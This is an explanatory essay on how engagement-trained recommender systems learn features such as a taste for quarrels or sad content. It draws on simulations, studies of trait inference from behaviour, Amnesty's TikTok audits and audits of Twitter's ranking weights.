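Now a new user, E, reacts to the political quarrel. Repeated updates take E's number to 0.71, and the model predicts that E will also react to the football quarrel but not to either calm post, even though it has no record of E's interest in football.

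That confidence comes from a table in which nobody cares about topic. Suppose four more users join, two who react only to the politics posts and two who react only to the football posts. The model now needs two numbers per post, for instance one for tone and one for topic:

- political quarrel (0.71, 0.71)
- football quarrel (0.71, −0.71)
- calm politics (−0.71, 0.71)
- calm football (−0.71, −0.71)

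E's single reaction fits a taste for quarrels and a taste for politics equally well. Training starts E's two numbers at zero and raises them equally, to (0.35, 0.35). The model then predicts a 50% chance that E reacts to the football quarrel, 50% for calm politics and 0% for calm football. If E also reacts to the football quarrel, E's numbers become (0.71, 0), and the model again predicts reactions to quarrels on either topic.

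The model doesn't have to store tone in a single entry. If the same four posts had the lists (1, 0), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the users' lists were rotated to match, the predictions would be identical. Neither entry alone would then separate quarrels from calm posts, but the first entry minus the second would be 1 for both quarrels and −1 for both calm posts. This is why researchers talk about a direction in an embedding, meaning a fixed weighted combination of its entries. Someone who inspected the entries one by one could miss the quarrel feature.

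### When the feature forms and when it doesn't

The model learns the factor in the example only because users differ. If all four had reacted to both quarrels and neither calm post, the adjustment for each post would account for the whole table, and the dot product would have nothing left to learn. The ranker would still put quarrels first for everyone, but only because each quarrel had been popular. The Upworthy headline experiments measured this kind of average effect. A model can learn a factor only if readers vary around the average, with some drawn to negative words much more than others.

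The pattern also has to recur across topics. Anger seems to qualify. Stafford's *The better algorithms of our nature* describes a study of American politicians' speeches and citizens' Twitter posts, which found that anger was the leading emotion on every topic and that angry tweets were more likely to be retweeted. Some users must also react to angry posts on more than one topic.

Suppose A and C see only the politics posts, while B and D see only the football posts. The model still separates quarrels from calm posts within each topic, but no user has reacted to both topics, so the signs it learns for one are independent of the signs it learns for the other. From a random start, the political quarrel is equally likely to share a sign with the football quarrel or with the calm football post. If E then reacts to the political quarrel, the model's guess about which football post E will react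 to is no better than chance.

A feature also forms only if it reduces the error by enough. Suppose eight of twelve users divide evenly by topic and the other four divide by tone. A model with one number per post fits best by separating politics from football, and it predicts 50% for every reaction by the four users who care about tone. A second number per post would capture their preferences. Too strong a pull towards zero can also stop a feature from forming. In the original table, the best fit leaves every number at zero when λ is 0.5 or above.

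Large rankers have hundreds of entries and learn from billions of reactions, so they can fit fairly weak patterns. They pick up whatever the posts have in common that helps predict who reacts. If the two quarrels in the example had also been the only posts published late at night, the same factor would have fitted late-night posts just as well.

### Carrying the feature to new posts

Matrix factorisation cannot make useful predictions about a post that nobody has seen, because it learns the post's list of numbers entirely from reactions. Engineers call this the cold-start problem, and it is serious for a feed of posts that are a few hours old.

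One remedy is to have a neural network, called a content encoder, compute the post's embedding from its text or images. The error then adjusts the encoder's parameters, which all posts share, instead of a separate list for each post. If A keeps reacting to posts in which people insult each other, training makes the encoder give insulting text an embedding close to A's. A quarrel about cooking then gets a similar embedding as soon as someone posts it. Sharing parameters also makes it less necessary for users to differ, since the encoder can learn that quarrels attract nearly everyone and apply this to new ones.

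Many companies train the encoder separately, rather than on reactions in this way, and feed its fixed output into the ranker. *SaviorRec* (2025) argues that a fixed encoder falls further and further behind what users are doing. It describes a system, tested on the shopping site Taobao, whose encoder was trained on behaviour as well as content so that the embeddings would reflect how shoppers respond.

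ByteDance went further with a search ranker for Douyin, its Chinese video app. In *LEMUR*, Han, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained the encoder and the ranker together on 3 billion examples from 70 days of searches. They trained the model to predict whether a user would watch a video for more than five seconds. They measured accuracy by QAUC, which is roughly the chance that the model scores a video the user watched above an unwatched one from the same search.

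| Version | Gain in QAUC over the existing ranker (0.644) |
|---|---|
| Encoder trained in advance, then fixed | 0.12% |
| Encoder trained alongside, but cut off from the ranker's errors | 0.50% |
| Encoder trained together with the ranker | 0.81% |

The gap between the last two rows is the best evidence here that reactions change what an encoder picks up. Even the cut-off version learned something from behaviour, because a second training objective pulled each search query towards the videos people had clicked on. Han and colleagues consider a gain of 0.1% large enough to matter to their users, so 0.31 points is substantial by their standards. But this gain in accuracy doesn't show which properties of the videos produced it.

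Watching a video for five seconds also takes little deliberation, so the encoder trained on the kind of label that haste distorts most. It could detect quarrels only from words, because its inputs were titles, on-screen text and at most 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each transcript. If two people shouted at each other in a video with a bland title, those inputs would contain almost no sign of it.

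Other designs avoid embeddings based on past reactions. *Sparse Contrastive Learning for Content-Based Cold Item Recommendation* (2026) trains an encoder to represent two items as similar when the same people tend to like them, and reports that this ranks new items better than earlier methods. *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (Meehan and Pauwels, 2026) uses embeddings in which most entries are zero. These embeddings are easier to interpret and gave more accurate recommendations of new items, particularly for users with several interests.

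A third approach changes how items are identified. Ordinary systems give each item an arbitrary identifier, and *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) points out that the model then shares nothing it learns between related items. A semantic ID is a short sequence of codes computed from an item's content, so similar items start with the same codes. A model that has learned that one code tends to follow another can apply this pattern to an item that was not in its training data.

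In *How Well Does Generative Recommendation Generalize?*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how well generative recommendation models generalise beyond the sequences in their training data. They asked models to predict each user's next item in seven public datasets covering product reviews, games and local businesses. A test case counted as memorisation if some user in the training data had gone straight from the last item to the correct one. It counted as generalisation if nobody had, but the model could infer the step from others. For example, if some users went from item 1 to item 2 and others from item 2 to item 3, the model could infer the step from 1 to 3.

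TIGER, which uses semantic IDs, beat SASRec, which uses ordinary IDs, on the generalisation cases in six of the seven datasets. SASRec was slightly ahead on Yelp, although the paper describes TIGER's advantage as consistent. On memorisation, SASRec did much better on three datasets and slightly better on a fourth, and TIGER led on the other three. Both models scored low on generalisation. On the sports dataset, TIGER scored 0.018 and SASRec 0.013, where 1 means always ranking the right item first.

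Ding and colleagues then found that, in many cases where no user had moved from one item to another, users had moved between other items that shared some of the same codes. Much of the apparent generalisation was therefore memory of moves between codes. This makes the choice of codes important for quarrels. If the codes group posts by topic, a political quarrel shares its codes with calm political posts, and the model extends a taste for quarrels to the wrong posts.

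X is an exception to the trend towards using content, since its ranker apparently works from identifiers. Grox includes embedders, but *X For You Feed Algorithm* presents them as tools for jobs such as spam detection, so the ranker can probably detect a new quarrel only through its author and first few reactions.

### Reading the history as a whole

Matrix factorisation squeezes everything a user has done into one list of numbers. Newer rankers keep the history as a sequence and decide, for each candidate post, which parts of it matter. In its simplest form, this step (attention) gives each past post j a weight:

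weight of j = exp(c·d_j) / Σ_k exp(c·d_k)

Here c is the embedding of the candidate, d_j is the embedding of past post j, and the sum runs over the whole history. The model then averages the past posts using these weights.

Suppose the first entry of each embedding tracks tone and the second tracks topic. A user has reacted to a political quarrel (1, 1), a football quarrel (1, −1) and a calm politics post (−1, 1). The candidate is a new football quarrel (1, −1). Its dot products with those three posts are 0, 2 and −2, so the softmax weights are 0.117, 0.867 and 0.016, and the weighted average is (0.97, −0.73). The dot product of this average with the candidate is 1.70. The same steps give −0.13 for a calm football post (−1, −1).

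A plain average of the three past posts would be (0.33, 0.33) and would give the new football quarrel a score of 0. Attention instead gives the most weight to the past post most similar to the candidate. Real rankers add trained parameters at each step and repeat the process through several layers. The arithmetic works only if the embeddings already encode tone, so attention both uses that feature and adds to the errors from which training forms it.

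X's ranker also uses the user's history in this way. Douyin's search ranker uses up to 1,000 past videos. When Han and colleagues removed the longest history, their 0.81% gain fell by 0.25 percentage points. In experiments by Ding and colleagues, however, both models predicted less well the further back the useful item was, and SASRec's predictions worsened faster.

### A simulated recommender with biased readers

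Outsiders can't see what a platform's live model has learned, but they can build a small recommender and give it users whose biases they know. Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi did this with simulated Twitter users in *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?* (2023), which was followed by a journal version, *Can a Single Line of Code Change Society?* (2024). They based the simulated users on French political accounts active in autumn 2021, and used real tweets to estimate how often each one posted, how far its views were from others' and how much of what it posted was negative.

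Each agent scrolls through its feed and stops to read some posts. The strength of its negativity bias sets how much more likely it is to stop at a negative post. Once it has read a post, its chance of sharing it depends on how close the author's opinion is to its own. The recommender is a set of decision trees trained to predict shares, and it ranks posts by those predictions.

The researchers compared three recommenders, each with different inputs, against a feed in reverse chronological order. Neg received a label for whether each post was negative and the share of negative posts among those the user had retweeted. Pop received only popularity data: how many retweets the post had, how many its author's posts usually got, and how often the user had retweeted that author. PopNeg received both sets of inputs.

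All three rankers showed agents a higher proportion of negative posts than the accounts they followed had produced. Neg showed the most, with 26% more negative content than the chronological feed. But Neg had negativity as a hand-made feature, so its result shows only that a ranker will use a label that helps it. Pop is the relevant case here, because it had no information about tone and still favoured negative posts.

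A retweet count can reflect readers' bias toward negative posts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose readers stop at 10% of neutral posts and 20% of negative ones. Author N writes negative posts 80% of the time, and author M 20% of the time. Readers then stop at 18% of N's posts and 12% of M's, so if they agree with both authors equally, N gets 50% more retweets. A ranker that uses only popularity puts N first.

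In simulations that began from random networks, the effect appeared whenever agents had any negativity bias, and was almost equally large whether the bias was weak or strong. Similarly, with the sorted films, ranking turned a tiny difference in predictions into a large gap in position. After two simulated months, agents who posted only negative content were more than twice as common among the most popular 1% as among all agents. The chronological feed also over-represented negative agents among the most popular, because readers stopped at their posts more often whatever the order.

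Chavalarias and colleagues also stress that some users met over 300% more negativity than their surroundings contained. The recommender can't explain these extreme cases, because they were about as common with the chronological feed, where 3.1% of agents had an exposure more than 3.5 times what their network produced. The share was 2.6% with Neg, 2.6% with Pop and 3.6% with PopNeg. The evidence for an algorithmic effect comes from the averages.

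The claim that maximising engagement "necessarily" overexposes people to negativity is also too strong for a simulation. The researchers gave the agents a negativity bias, with its strength estimated from data, and the recommender optimised only for shares. A ranker that subtracts points for "not interested" clicks and reports, as X's does, might behave differently. The simulation shows that a recommender with no input for tone can turn its readers' bias into a more negative feed.

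### Quarrels or quarrelsome authors

Pop also illustrates the main alternative to the account of quarrel features given so far. It had learned about authors and popularity, which happened to go with negativity, and nothing about negative posts themselves. When Chavalarias and colleagues checked which inputs their recommenders relied on, the number of times a user had interacted with an author was by far the most informative. A real ranker that fills a feed with quarrels may likewise have learned only that certain people react to certain accounts, or that members of a community react to whatever its other members react to.

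This is plausible because Han and colleagues say that rankers learn identifiers first, so most of the useful signal ends up there and the embeddings of content stay poorly trained. The ranker on X has little except identifiers to learn from. The prediction for user E in the worked example also needed no concept of a quarrel, since a list of pairs of posts that attract the same people would have done equally well. If A reacted to the football quarrel straight after the political one, the prediction for E was memorisation as Ding and colleagues use the term.

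Following accounts can't be the whole explanation. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, studied an Indian video platform where people rarely follow each other, and found that the platform had tuned some users' feeds to hateful posts based on their past engagement. Habib and Nithyanand (2025), in *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, audited YouTube with artificial users programmed to have emotional preferences, and found that its recommendations reinforced negative emotions. But a recommender could produce either result by tracking which creators supply hatred or sadness.

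Whether a model relies on authors or on tone may make little difference to the user, since the feed contains quarrels either way, but it matters for predicting what the system will promote next. A model that relies on authors will promote a calm post by someone who usually picks fights, and it will be slow to promote a fight started by a new account. A model that represents tone will do the reverse, so any new account can gain reach by being rude.

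A test can use exactly those cases. Take a user who reacts to quarrels, and ask the ranker about posts it has not trained on:

| Held-out post | Prediction if the model tracks tone | Prediction if it tracks authors |
|---|---|---|
| Quarrel by a quarrelsome author | High | High |
| Calm post by a quarrelsome author | Low | High |
| Quarrel by a calm author | High | Low |
| Calm post by a calm author | Low | Low |

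An ordinary test set consists mostly of cases from the first and last rows, because people's posts usually fit their character, so a high overall score can't settle the question. Researchers can settle it by testing the model on cases from the middle rows and checking its predictions against what users went on to do.

A stricter version also removes communities. The researchers leave a whole topic, such as cooking, out of training, along with everyone who posts about it and every reaction to it. They then pick one group of users who react to quarrels on other topics and another who prefer calm posts on those topics, and give the model a quarrel and a calm post by each cooking author. They subtract the second group's predicted preference for the quarrel from the first group's. A model that had learned tone perfectly in the small example would score (1 − 0) − (0 − 1) = 2. One that had learned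 only about authors and communities would have no relevant information about the cooking posts and would score about 0. Ding and colleagues' split into seen and unseen transitions is a good template for this, with tone and topic in place of pairs of items.

Even then, an encoder might have learned only a few insulting words that appear in arguments on any topic, and would miss a polite quarrel. Researchers could test this by rewriting posts. In *Negativity sells?*, Trattner (2024) used a language model to change the emotional framing of news articles in a recommender. The same method could produce pairs of posts with the same author and subject but different tones, including some hostile versions without obvious insults. Rewriting may also change a post's length or clarity, so researchers would need to keep these the same.

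None of this works directly on a ranker that receives no text, because it treats both versions of a post identically until people react. Researchers would instead have to give the model some reactions and hide the rest. For example, they could include reactions to a new post from a few users who enjoy football quarrels, then look at the model's predictions for users who enjoy political quarrels but follow none of the same accounts. If those predictions rise more than they do for other people interested in politics, the model has linked the two groups through something broader than a shared community. Someone would still have to read the posts to find out whether the link is a taste for quarrels.

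## What behaviour reveals about individual users' traits

A psychological trait is a lasting characteristic on which people differ, such as anxiety or openness. In the small example with quarrels, training gave user E the number 0.71 after E reacted to a political argument. E never answered a question about any such trait, so we can't assume the number describes E's character.

It takes separate evidence to show that a trait can be inferred from someone's history, that their feed differs because of that trait, and that the difference harms them. Most studies supply evidence for only one of these claims.

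### How a mood can end up in a number

Once the posts have their numbers, repeated updates bring each user's number to roughly the value that a formula gives directly. For a single factor, it is

p = Σ q(r − m) / Σ (q² + λ)

The sums run over the posts the user has seen. As before, q is the post's number, r is 1 if the user reacted and 0 if not, and λ is the pull towards zero. Here, m is the average reaction rate.

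Suppose q is 1 for sad posts and 0 for all others, λ is 0, and people react to 25% of sad posts on average. Someone who reacts to 30 out of 100 sad posts gets (30 × 0.75 − 70 × 0.25) / 100 = 0.05, and someone who reacts to 20 gets −0.05. The number is the person's reaction rate to sad posts minus the average rate.

Now suppose that people in a low mood react to 30% of sad posts and everyone else to 20%. Mood then affects each person's number, even though nobody asked about it. The table gives the approximate chance that a randomly chosen person in a low mood has a higher number than a randomly chosen person who isn't. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

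| Sad posts each person has seen | Everyone in a group reacts at the same rate | People vary within each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 67% |
| 100 | 95% | 74% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 76% |

In the last column, individual rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around the group's average. This is more realistic, since many cheerful people love sad songs. Extra data soon stops helping, because the remaining uncertainty comes from real overlap between the groups. A long history therefore reveals a trait well only if people with that trait have distinctive tastes.

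Nothing in the number links 0.05 to a low mood. To make that link, someone needs data on people whose moods they already know.

### Personality from Facebook Likes

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used Facebook Likes, detailed demographic profiles and the results of several psychometric tests from more than 58,000 volunteers. The volunteers had an average of 170 Likes each, according to course slides from EPFL, a Swiss university.

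The researchers first reduced the table of users and Likes to a short list of numbers for each user. This is the same kind of compression as matrix factorisation, and it used no information about traits. They then fitted a regression that weighted these numbers to predict a trait, using logistic regression for yes-or-no attributes and linear regression for scores, such as those on a personality test.

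The model correctly distinguished African Americans from white Americans in 95% of cases, gay from heterosexual men in 88%, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%. It also predicted intelligence, happiness, use of addictive substances and personality, with varying accuracy. For openness, its accuracy was close to test-retest accuracy, which is how well a person's score on a standard test predicts their score when they retake it. Its predictions of the other personality traits did not come as close.

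An accuracy of 88% here means that if the model compares two people, one from each group, it ranks them in the right order 88% of the time. It can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 have some condition and a model separates them from the rest with the same 88% accuracy. If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, a threshold low enough to catch 25 of the 50 will also flag about 46 people who don't have the condition.

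Evidence this weak would make a poor diagnostic test, but a recommender can still make good use of it. The evidence is useful whenever it improves the recommender's predictions on average, and when the recommender misjudges someone, that person just scrolls past a post.

Kosinski and colleagues studied records of Facebook Likes and didn't examine any feed. A Like is a fairly deliberate, public act, while a recommender's data include pauses that people may not notice themselves. Pauses could reveal more or less about mood than Likes do, and we can't tell which from the Likes data.

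### Classifiers that recover private attributes

Security researchers have since studied the same kind of prediction as a threat, which they call an attribute inference attack. *RAID* (2025) describes these attacks and proposes a defence. An attacker collects the histories of people who have disclosed an attribute, trains a classifier on them, and applies it to people who have kept that attribute private. In an earlier study that *RAID* cites, logistic regression was enough to predict users' gender from their film ratings.

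Withholding personal information only partly protects users from attacks that infer it from their tastes. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that these attacks can succeed even against users who take steps to protect their privacy, if others in the same system do not. The classifier learns the link between tastes and attributes from those other users.

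A recommender can also speed this up by choosing which items to ask about. *Recommending with an Agenda* (2013) describes a system that uses matrix factorisation both to recommend items and to infer an attribute that the user has withheld. It asks the user to rate the item that should give it the most confident guess. Suppose that 80% of men and 30% of women like film A, while 55% of men and 45% of women like film B. If the user is equally likely to be a man or a woman, the system would guess correctly 75% of the time after asking about A and 55% after asking about B, so it asks about A. An ordinary feed also learns most about new users from posts that divide opinion in this way, though it is not designed to infer withheld attributes.

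This work doesn't cover psychological attributes. *RAID* lists gender, location, political views and sexual orientation as typical targets, and *A Deep Dive* lists age, gender, political opinions and income. The evidence on personality and happiness comes from the Likes study, which didn't involve a recommender.

The attacks that *RAID* describes use a user's history itself, such as their ratings, rather than an embedding computed from it. The embedding can't reveal more than the history does, and it may reveal less, because training keeps only what helps to predict reactions. A direct test would need volunteers who fill in a clinical questionnaire and a platform willing to share their embeddings. Researchers would train a simple classifier to predict the questionnaire results from the embeddings of some volunteers, then test it on the rest. They would also need to compare it with a classifier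 that uses only age and gender, since depression rates differ by both, to check whether the embeddings reveal more about mood than demographics do.

Even a success would show only that the information is present, not that the ranker uses it. Researchers need other tools to look for the feature itself, such as sparse autoencoders, which break an embedding into a few components that people can try to name.

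### TikTok accounts that posed as 13-year-olds

Outsiders can more easily test whether feeds differ. For its report *Driven into the Darkness* (2023), Amnesty International worked with the Algorithmic Transparency Institute and AI Forensics to run 40 automated TikTok accounts posing as 13-year-olds, 20 in the US and 20 in Kenya. Each account scrolled through the For You feed for just under an hour a day over ten days. The accounts never liked, searched for or followed anything, and signalled interest only by watching a video twice if its description contained a term from a list.

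| Terms that made an account watch twice | Share of US feeds with mental-health terms |
|---|---|
| 150 mental-health terms | Peaked at 40–55% between days 5 and 8 |
| The same 150, then only 64 darker ones from halfway | Similar peak, then a fall |
| The 150 plus 480 general terms (pets, travel, comedy) | Under 1% |
| The 480 general terms only | 2–4% in three of five accounts |

TikTok disabled nine of the Kenyan accounts before the study ended, leaving 31, which Amnesty's researchers considered too few for statistical tests. Some accounts reached their first peak after 500 to 600 videos, others only after 1,500 to 2,000.

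Three reviewers then classified each of 540 videos by hand. The share they judged potentially harmful rose from 17% on the first day to 44% on the tenth. The videos came from only four accounts, all in the two groups that rewatched only mental-health videos. The "potentially harmful" category is also broad. Of the 147 videos in it, 68 showed people speaking about their own anxiety, depression or self-harm without romanticising it. Another 20 glamorised or trivialised such problems, or encouraged or described self-harm or suicide. Amnesty argues, reasonably, that even the milder videos can do damage when they fill a feed, but the classification can't test this.

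In the third row of the table, accounts that rewatched both mental-health and general videos saw almost no mental-health videos, fewer than some accounts that showed no interest in the subject. Amnesty International admits that this looks contradictory and suggests that general videos were more plentiful. Real teenagers have mixed interests, so the steep rise may apply mainly to people whose viewing has already narrowed.

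However, the bots recognised videos only by terms in the description, and 76 of the 147 potentially harmful videos had no term from the list. A person would have reacted to the music or to a crying face. When researchers scrolled by hand on three more accounts, in Kenya, the Philippines and the US, the feeds changed much faster. In the US, 57% of videos concerned mental health from the 20th video onwards, less than three minutes in. In Kenya the change took 20 minutes, after which 72% of videos concerned mental health.

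None of these accounts reflected a real person's mood. They show that the ranking depends on behaviour, since watching sad videos twice brings more of them, but a psychology student could watch the same way as a depressed teenager. The US accounts that switched to the darker list found few matching videos to rewatch, so their share of mental-health videos fell. That looks more like a system following recent viewing than one that has classified a user as depressed, though the share did not fall for the two Kenyan accounts that lasted through the same switch.

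Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) repeated the exercise in France. TikTok showed depressive videos in under an hour to teenage accounts that signalled an interest in sadness or mental health. Within three to four hours, it showed them videos that romanticised suicide or in which young people shared suicidal intentions. According to *Amnesty France Files DSA Complaint Accusing TikTok of Steering Teens Into Self‑Harm*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, the test used three accounts set to age 13 and another 12 automated ones. The main result held up two years later in another country, again with a small number of accounts.

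### What TikTok said

In a July 2023 reply to Amnesty International, TikTok said that it interrupts repetitive patterns so that content which is fine in small amounts doesn't appear in clusters. It also pointed to a button that refreshes the feed and to keyword filters. In a second reply that October, it said that its systems for limiting such clusters cover misery, hopelessness and sadness, and that it was adding more mental-health topics.

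In its October letter, TikTok also denied that it works out sensitive information, "such as sexual orientation or race", from what people watch, arguing that not everyone who enjoys baking videos is a baker. TikTok was responding to a claim about LGBTQ+ content, and its denial doesn't mention mood. Even if the denial covers mood, it is compatible with everything Amnesty observed. A feed can fill with sad videos because a user's score on some factor rose, without any database recording that the user is sad.

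To spread out videos about hopelessness, TikTok has to recognise them, so it must have some hand-made category for the videos even if it has none for the viewers. In Amnesty's test, this safeguard either didn't apply to most of these videos or was too weak to keep them from filling much of the feed.

### ADHD and losing track of time

Whether a feed harms people with a trait is a separate question from whether their behaviour reveals it. Many people with ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder), for example, describe "time blindness", a difficulty in sensing how much time has passed, so an endless feed seems likely to suit them badly.

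In 2024 Khan, Knijnenburg and Dixon interviewed six users with ADHD and proposed an initial theory that personalised recommendations worsen existing problems with self-regulation, which then damages people's relationships. *r/ADHD* (2026) analysed posts from the Reddit forum of that name, whose members wrote about trouble starting tasks and putting digital media down. Tools meant to help often required the effort they were supposed to save, and people blamed themselves when the tools failed.

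These self-reports don't show that any model represents ADHD. Without a comparison group, they also can't show that people with ADHD fare worse than others with the same feed. Six interviews can suggest a mechanism but are too few to show how common it is, and people who post on a support forum are probably those who are struggling.

A recommender could harm people with ADHD more than others even if it showed everyone the same feed. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive scrolling, a user keeps scrolling for an average of p/(1 − p) items after losing interest, where p is the chance that the next item appeals to impulse. If p were 0.8 for most people and 0.9 for someone with ADHD, most people would view an average of 4 extra items and the person with ADHD 9.

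A ranker could make this worse by learning that certain users keep watching long after midnight and showing them whatever keeps them watching. It could do so without distinguishing ADHD from insomnia or a night shift. To show that rankings differ by diagnosis, researchers would have to compare the feeds of people with and without ADHD who have similar stated interests.

### Whether the feed serves an interest

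TikTok's remark about bakers suggests a more generous reading, in which the feed shows people with a condition videos about it because they want to see them, and some do. *I've Become More Myself*, an interview study with 32 people with ADHD, explored how ADHD communities on short-video platforms affected their self-understanding, emotional wellbeing and relationships. The participants described a more nuanced relationship with these platforms than research on sleep and attention problems suggests. Many of the videos that Amnesty's reviewers counted as potentially harmful were similar to what these communities share, with people talking about their own experience.

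If a feed only matches a person's existing interests, it should show roughly as much of a subject as they already choose. Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025) provide a way to check this in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*. They paired film ratings and likes on fan fiction with content warnings written by users, and trained recommenders on the ratings and likes alone. They measure amplification by dividing the share of recommended items that carry a warning by the share in the user's history, then subtracting 1. If 10% of the stories someone liked carry a mental-health warning and 20% of their recommendations do, the amplification is 100%.

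Fan fiction with a mental-health warning was neither reliably more nor less popular than other fan fiction, so popularity alone would do little to make a recommender promote it. A reader who is recommended a lot of it probably sees it because of their own past behaviour, which fits the generous interpretation.

However, the measure depends on what counts as history. Amnesty's accounts in the first row of the table rewatched only mental-health videos, so a feed with 50% of such videos contains a smaller share of them than the accounts' rewatching did. That share is still far larger than among all the videos the accounts scrolled past on the first day. Rewatching a video is closer to a choice than letting it play, but people also rewatch videos that upset them.

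A user's interests can also change faster than their feed. Luis, a 21-year-old student in Manila with bipolar disorder, told Amnesty International that about 80% of his feed concerned mental health when he was low. He wanted those videos on anxious days, but they kept coming on happy days, which he said messed him up. Even an accurate record of his past interests wouldn't fix this problem. Amnesty recruited in the Philippines partly through mental-health organisations, so his account can't show how common the problem is.

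The generous reading rests on the idea that giving people what they prefer makes them better off. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) identifies this as the usual justification for recommenders and argues that the systems lack a coherent moral foundation. Evidence can still help with part of the dispute, because pressing TikTok's refresh button is a deliberate choice and TikTok is able to count the resets. If users with many sad videos in their feeds reset them much more often than other users do, the claim that the feed serves their interest becomes hard to defend.

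## Attention to conflict: what audits of Twitter and X found

Outsiders have studied how ranking affects conflict more closely on Twitter, which became X in July 2023, than on any other platform. Users can switch from the ranked feed to one that lists recent posts from the accounts they follow, so researchers can compare the two. The company also published its action weights, the multipliers in its scoring formula, in 2023 and again in 2026.

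### How the weight on replies favours quarrels

Suppose the ranker predicts a 10% chance that a user will like a calm post and a 1% chance that they will reply to it. For a quarrelsome post, it predicts a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, the calm post scores 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 and the quarrelsome post scores 0.04 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.54. If the two actions counted equally, the calm post would rank higher, with 0.11 against 0.09. The quarrelsome post ranks higher whenever a reply counts more than 1.5 times as much as a like.

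X's ranking algorithm gives replies much more weight than likes. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 5 for a reply in the August 2026 release. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) dates that release to 13 August. The gap between likes and replies was wider in 2023, when the weights were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a developer's notes on the code, also lists a weight of 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with.

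| Weights | Like | Reply | Score of the calm post | Score of the quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (invented) | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Twitter, 2023 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.185 | 0.695 |
| X, August 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The 2023 figures come from Twitter's machine-learning repository. In the main code, the same weights were adjustable settings that defaulted to zero, and Twitter replaced the file after its first release, so outsiders cannot tell which values applied on a given day.

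A large weight on replies can be explained by how rare replies are. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog's reading of the August code, notes that the weights allow for how often people take each action. Without a large multiplier, the low predicted probability of a reply would barely affect a post's score. The weight also applies to replies that involve no conflict, such as answers to a post asking for the best bakery in Leeds. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* concludes that controversial posts "systematically" outrank agreeable ones, but this is true only if controversy draws more replies, which depends on users.

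Quarrels also rank above calm posts only if people who dislike them tend to reply and seldom click "not interested", which has a weight of about −43 in the August 2026 weights. In the example with those weights, the quarrel leads by 0.17, so it would fall behind the calm post if its chance of a "not interested" click were 0.4 percentage points higher.

### An audit of 806 Twitter users

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter's ranked feed favoured such posts. They preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 806 US users through an online work platform between 11 and 27 February 2023. Each participant installed a Chrome extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed while an overlay hid the page. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent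 tweets from the accounts the participant followed.

Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order, so a tweet's position did not reveal which feed it came from. For each tweet, they judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged how partisan it was, whether it expressed out-group animosity (hostility towards the opposing side), and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side.

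| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Author's sadness | +0.22 |
| Author's anxiety | +0.23 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's anger, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
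| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 |

A standard deviation here measures how much ratings vary in the chronological feed. Roughly, if the ratings of single tweets followed bell curves of equal width, a random tweet from the ranked feed would seem angrier than a random one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time at +0.47 and 57% at +0.24, compared with 50% if the feeds were identical. These differences are moderate, and a user would probably not notice them from one tweet to the next, but they apply to every visit.

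Milli and colleagues tested 26 outcomes, and those that passed the usual 5% threshold remained significant after a correction for testing so many. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, reasoning that a platform wants people to come back. Readers did report more happiness, but they also reported more of the other three emotions, including anger.

### Separating the ranking from the user's choices

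Earlier researchers had found that angry tweets attract more engagement, but people may choose to follow angry accounts. The chronological feed controls for this because it shows the result of those choices without any ranking.

The baseline doesn't account for users' preferences among a single account's tweets. Someone might follow a commentator because they enjoy his angriest tweets and have no way to ask for only those. A ranker that picked them out would be doing what the user wanted. An audit from around the same time by Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, who also worked together on the simulation of French political accounts, has the same limit. Milli and colleagues report that it used the same kind of baseline and found that Twitter's ranking selected more emotionally charged tweets. This is useful confirmation from a separate group of users, but it doesn't show whether those users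 wanted the more emotional tweets.

Users rated the political tweets chosen by the ranker lower than those in the chronological feed, as the bottom of the table shows. If the ranker had only been finding the political tweets they would have picked for themselves, users should have rated its selection at least as highly. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. For political tweets, the evidence therefore fits the view that a ranker trained on engagement learns from automatic behaviour that can differ from what people say they want.

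For tweets as a whole, however, users slightly preferred the ranked feed to the chronological one, which counts against the claim that the ranking works against users in general. As in the Facebook audit, some people may have given the answer that sounded better, and this audit has no measure of deliberate behaviour, such as muting, to check their answers against.

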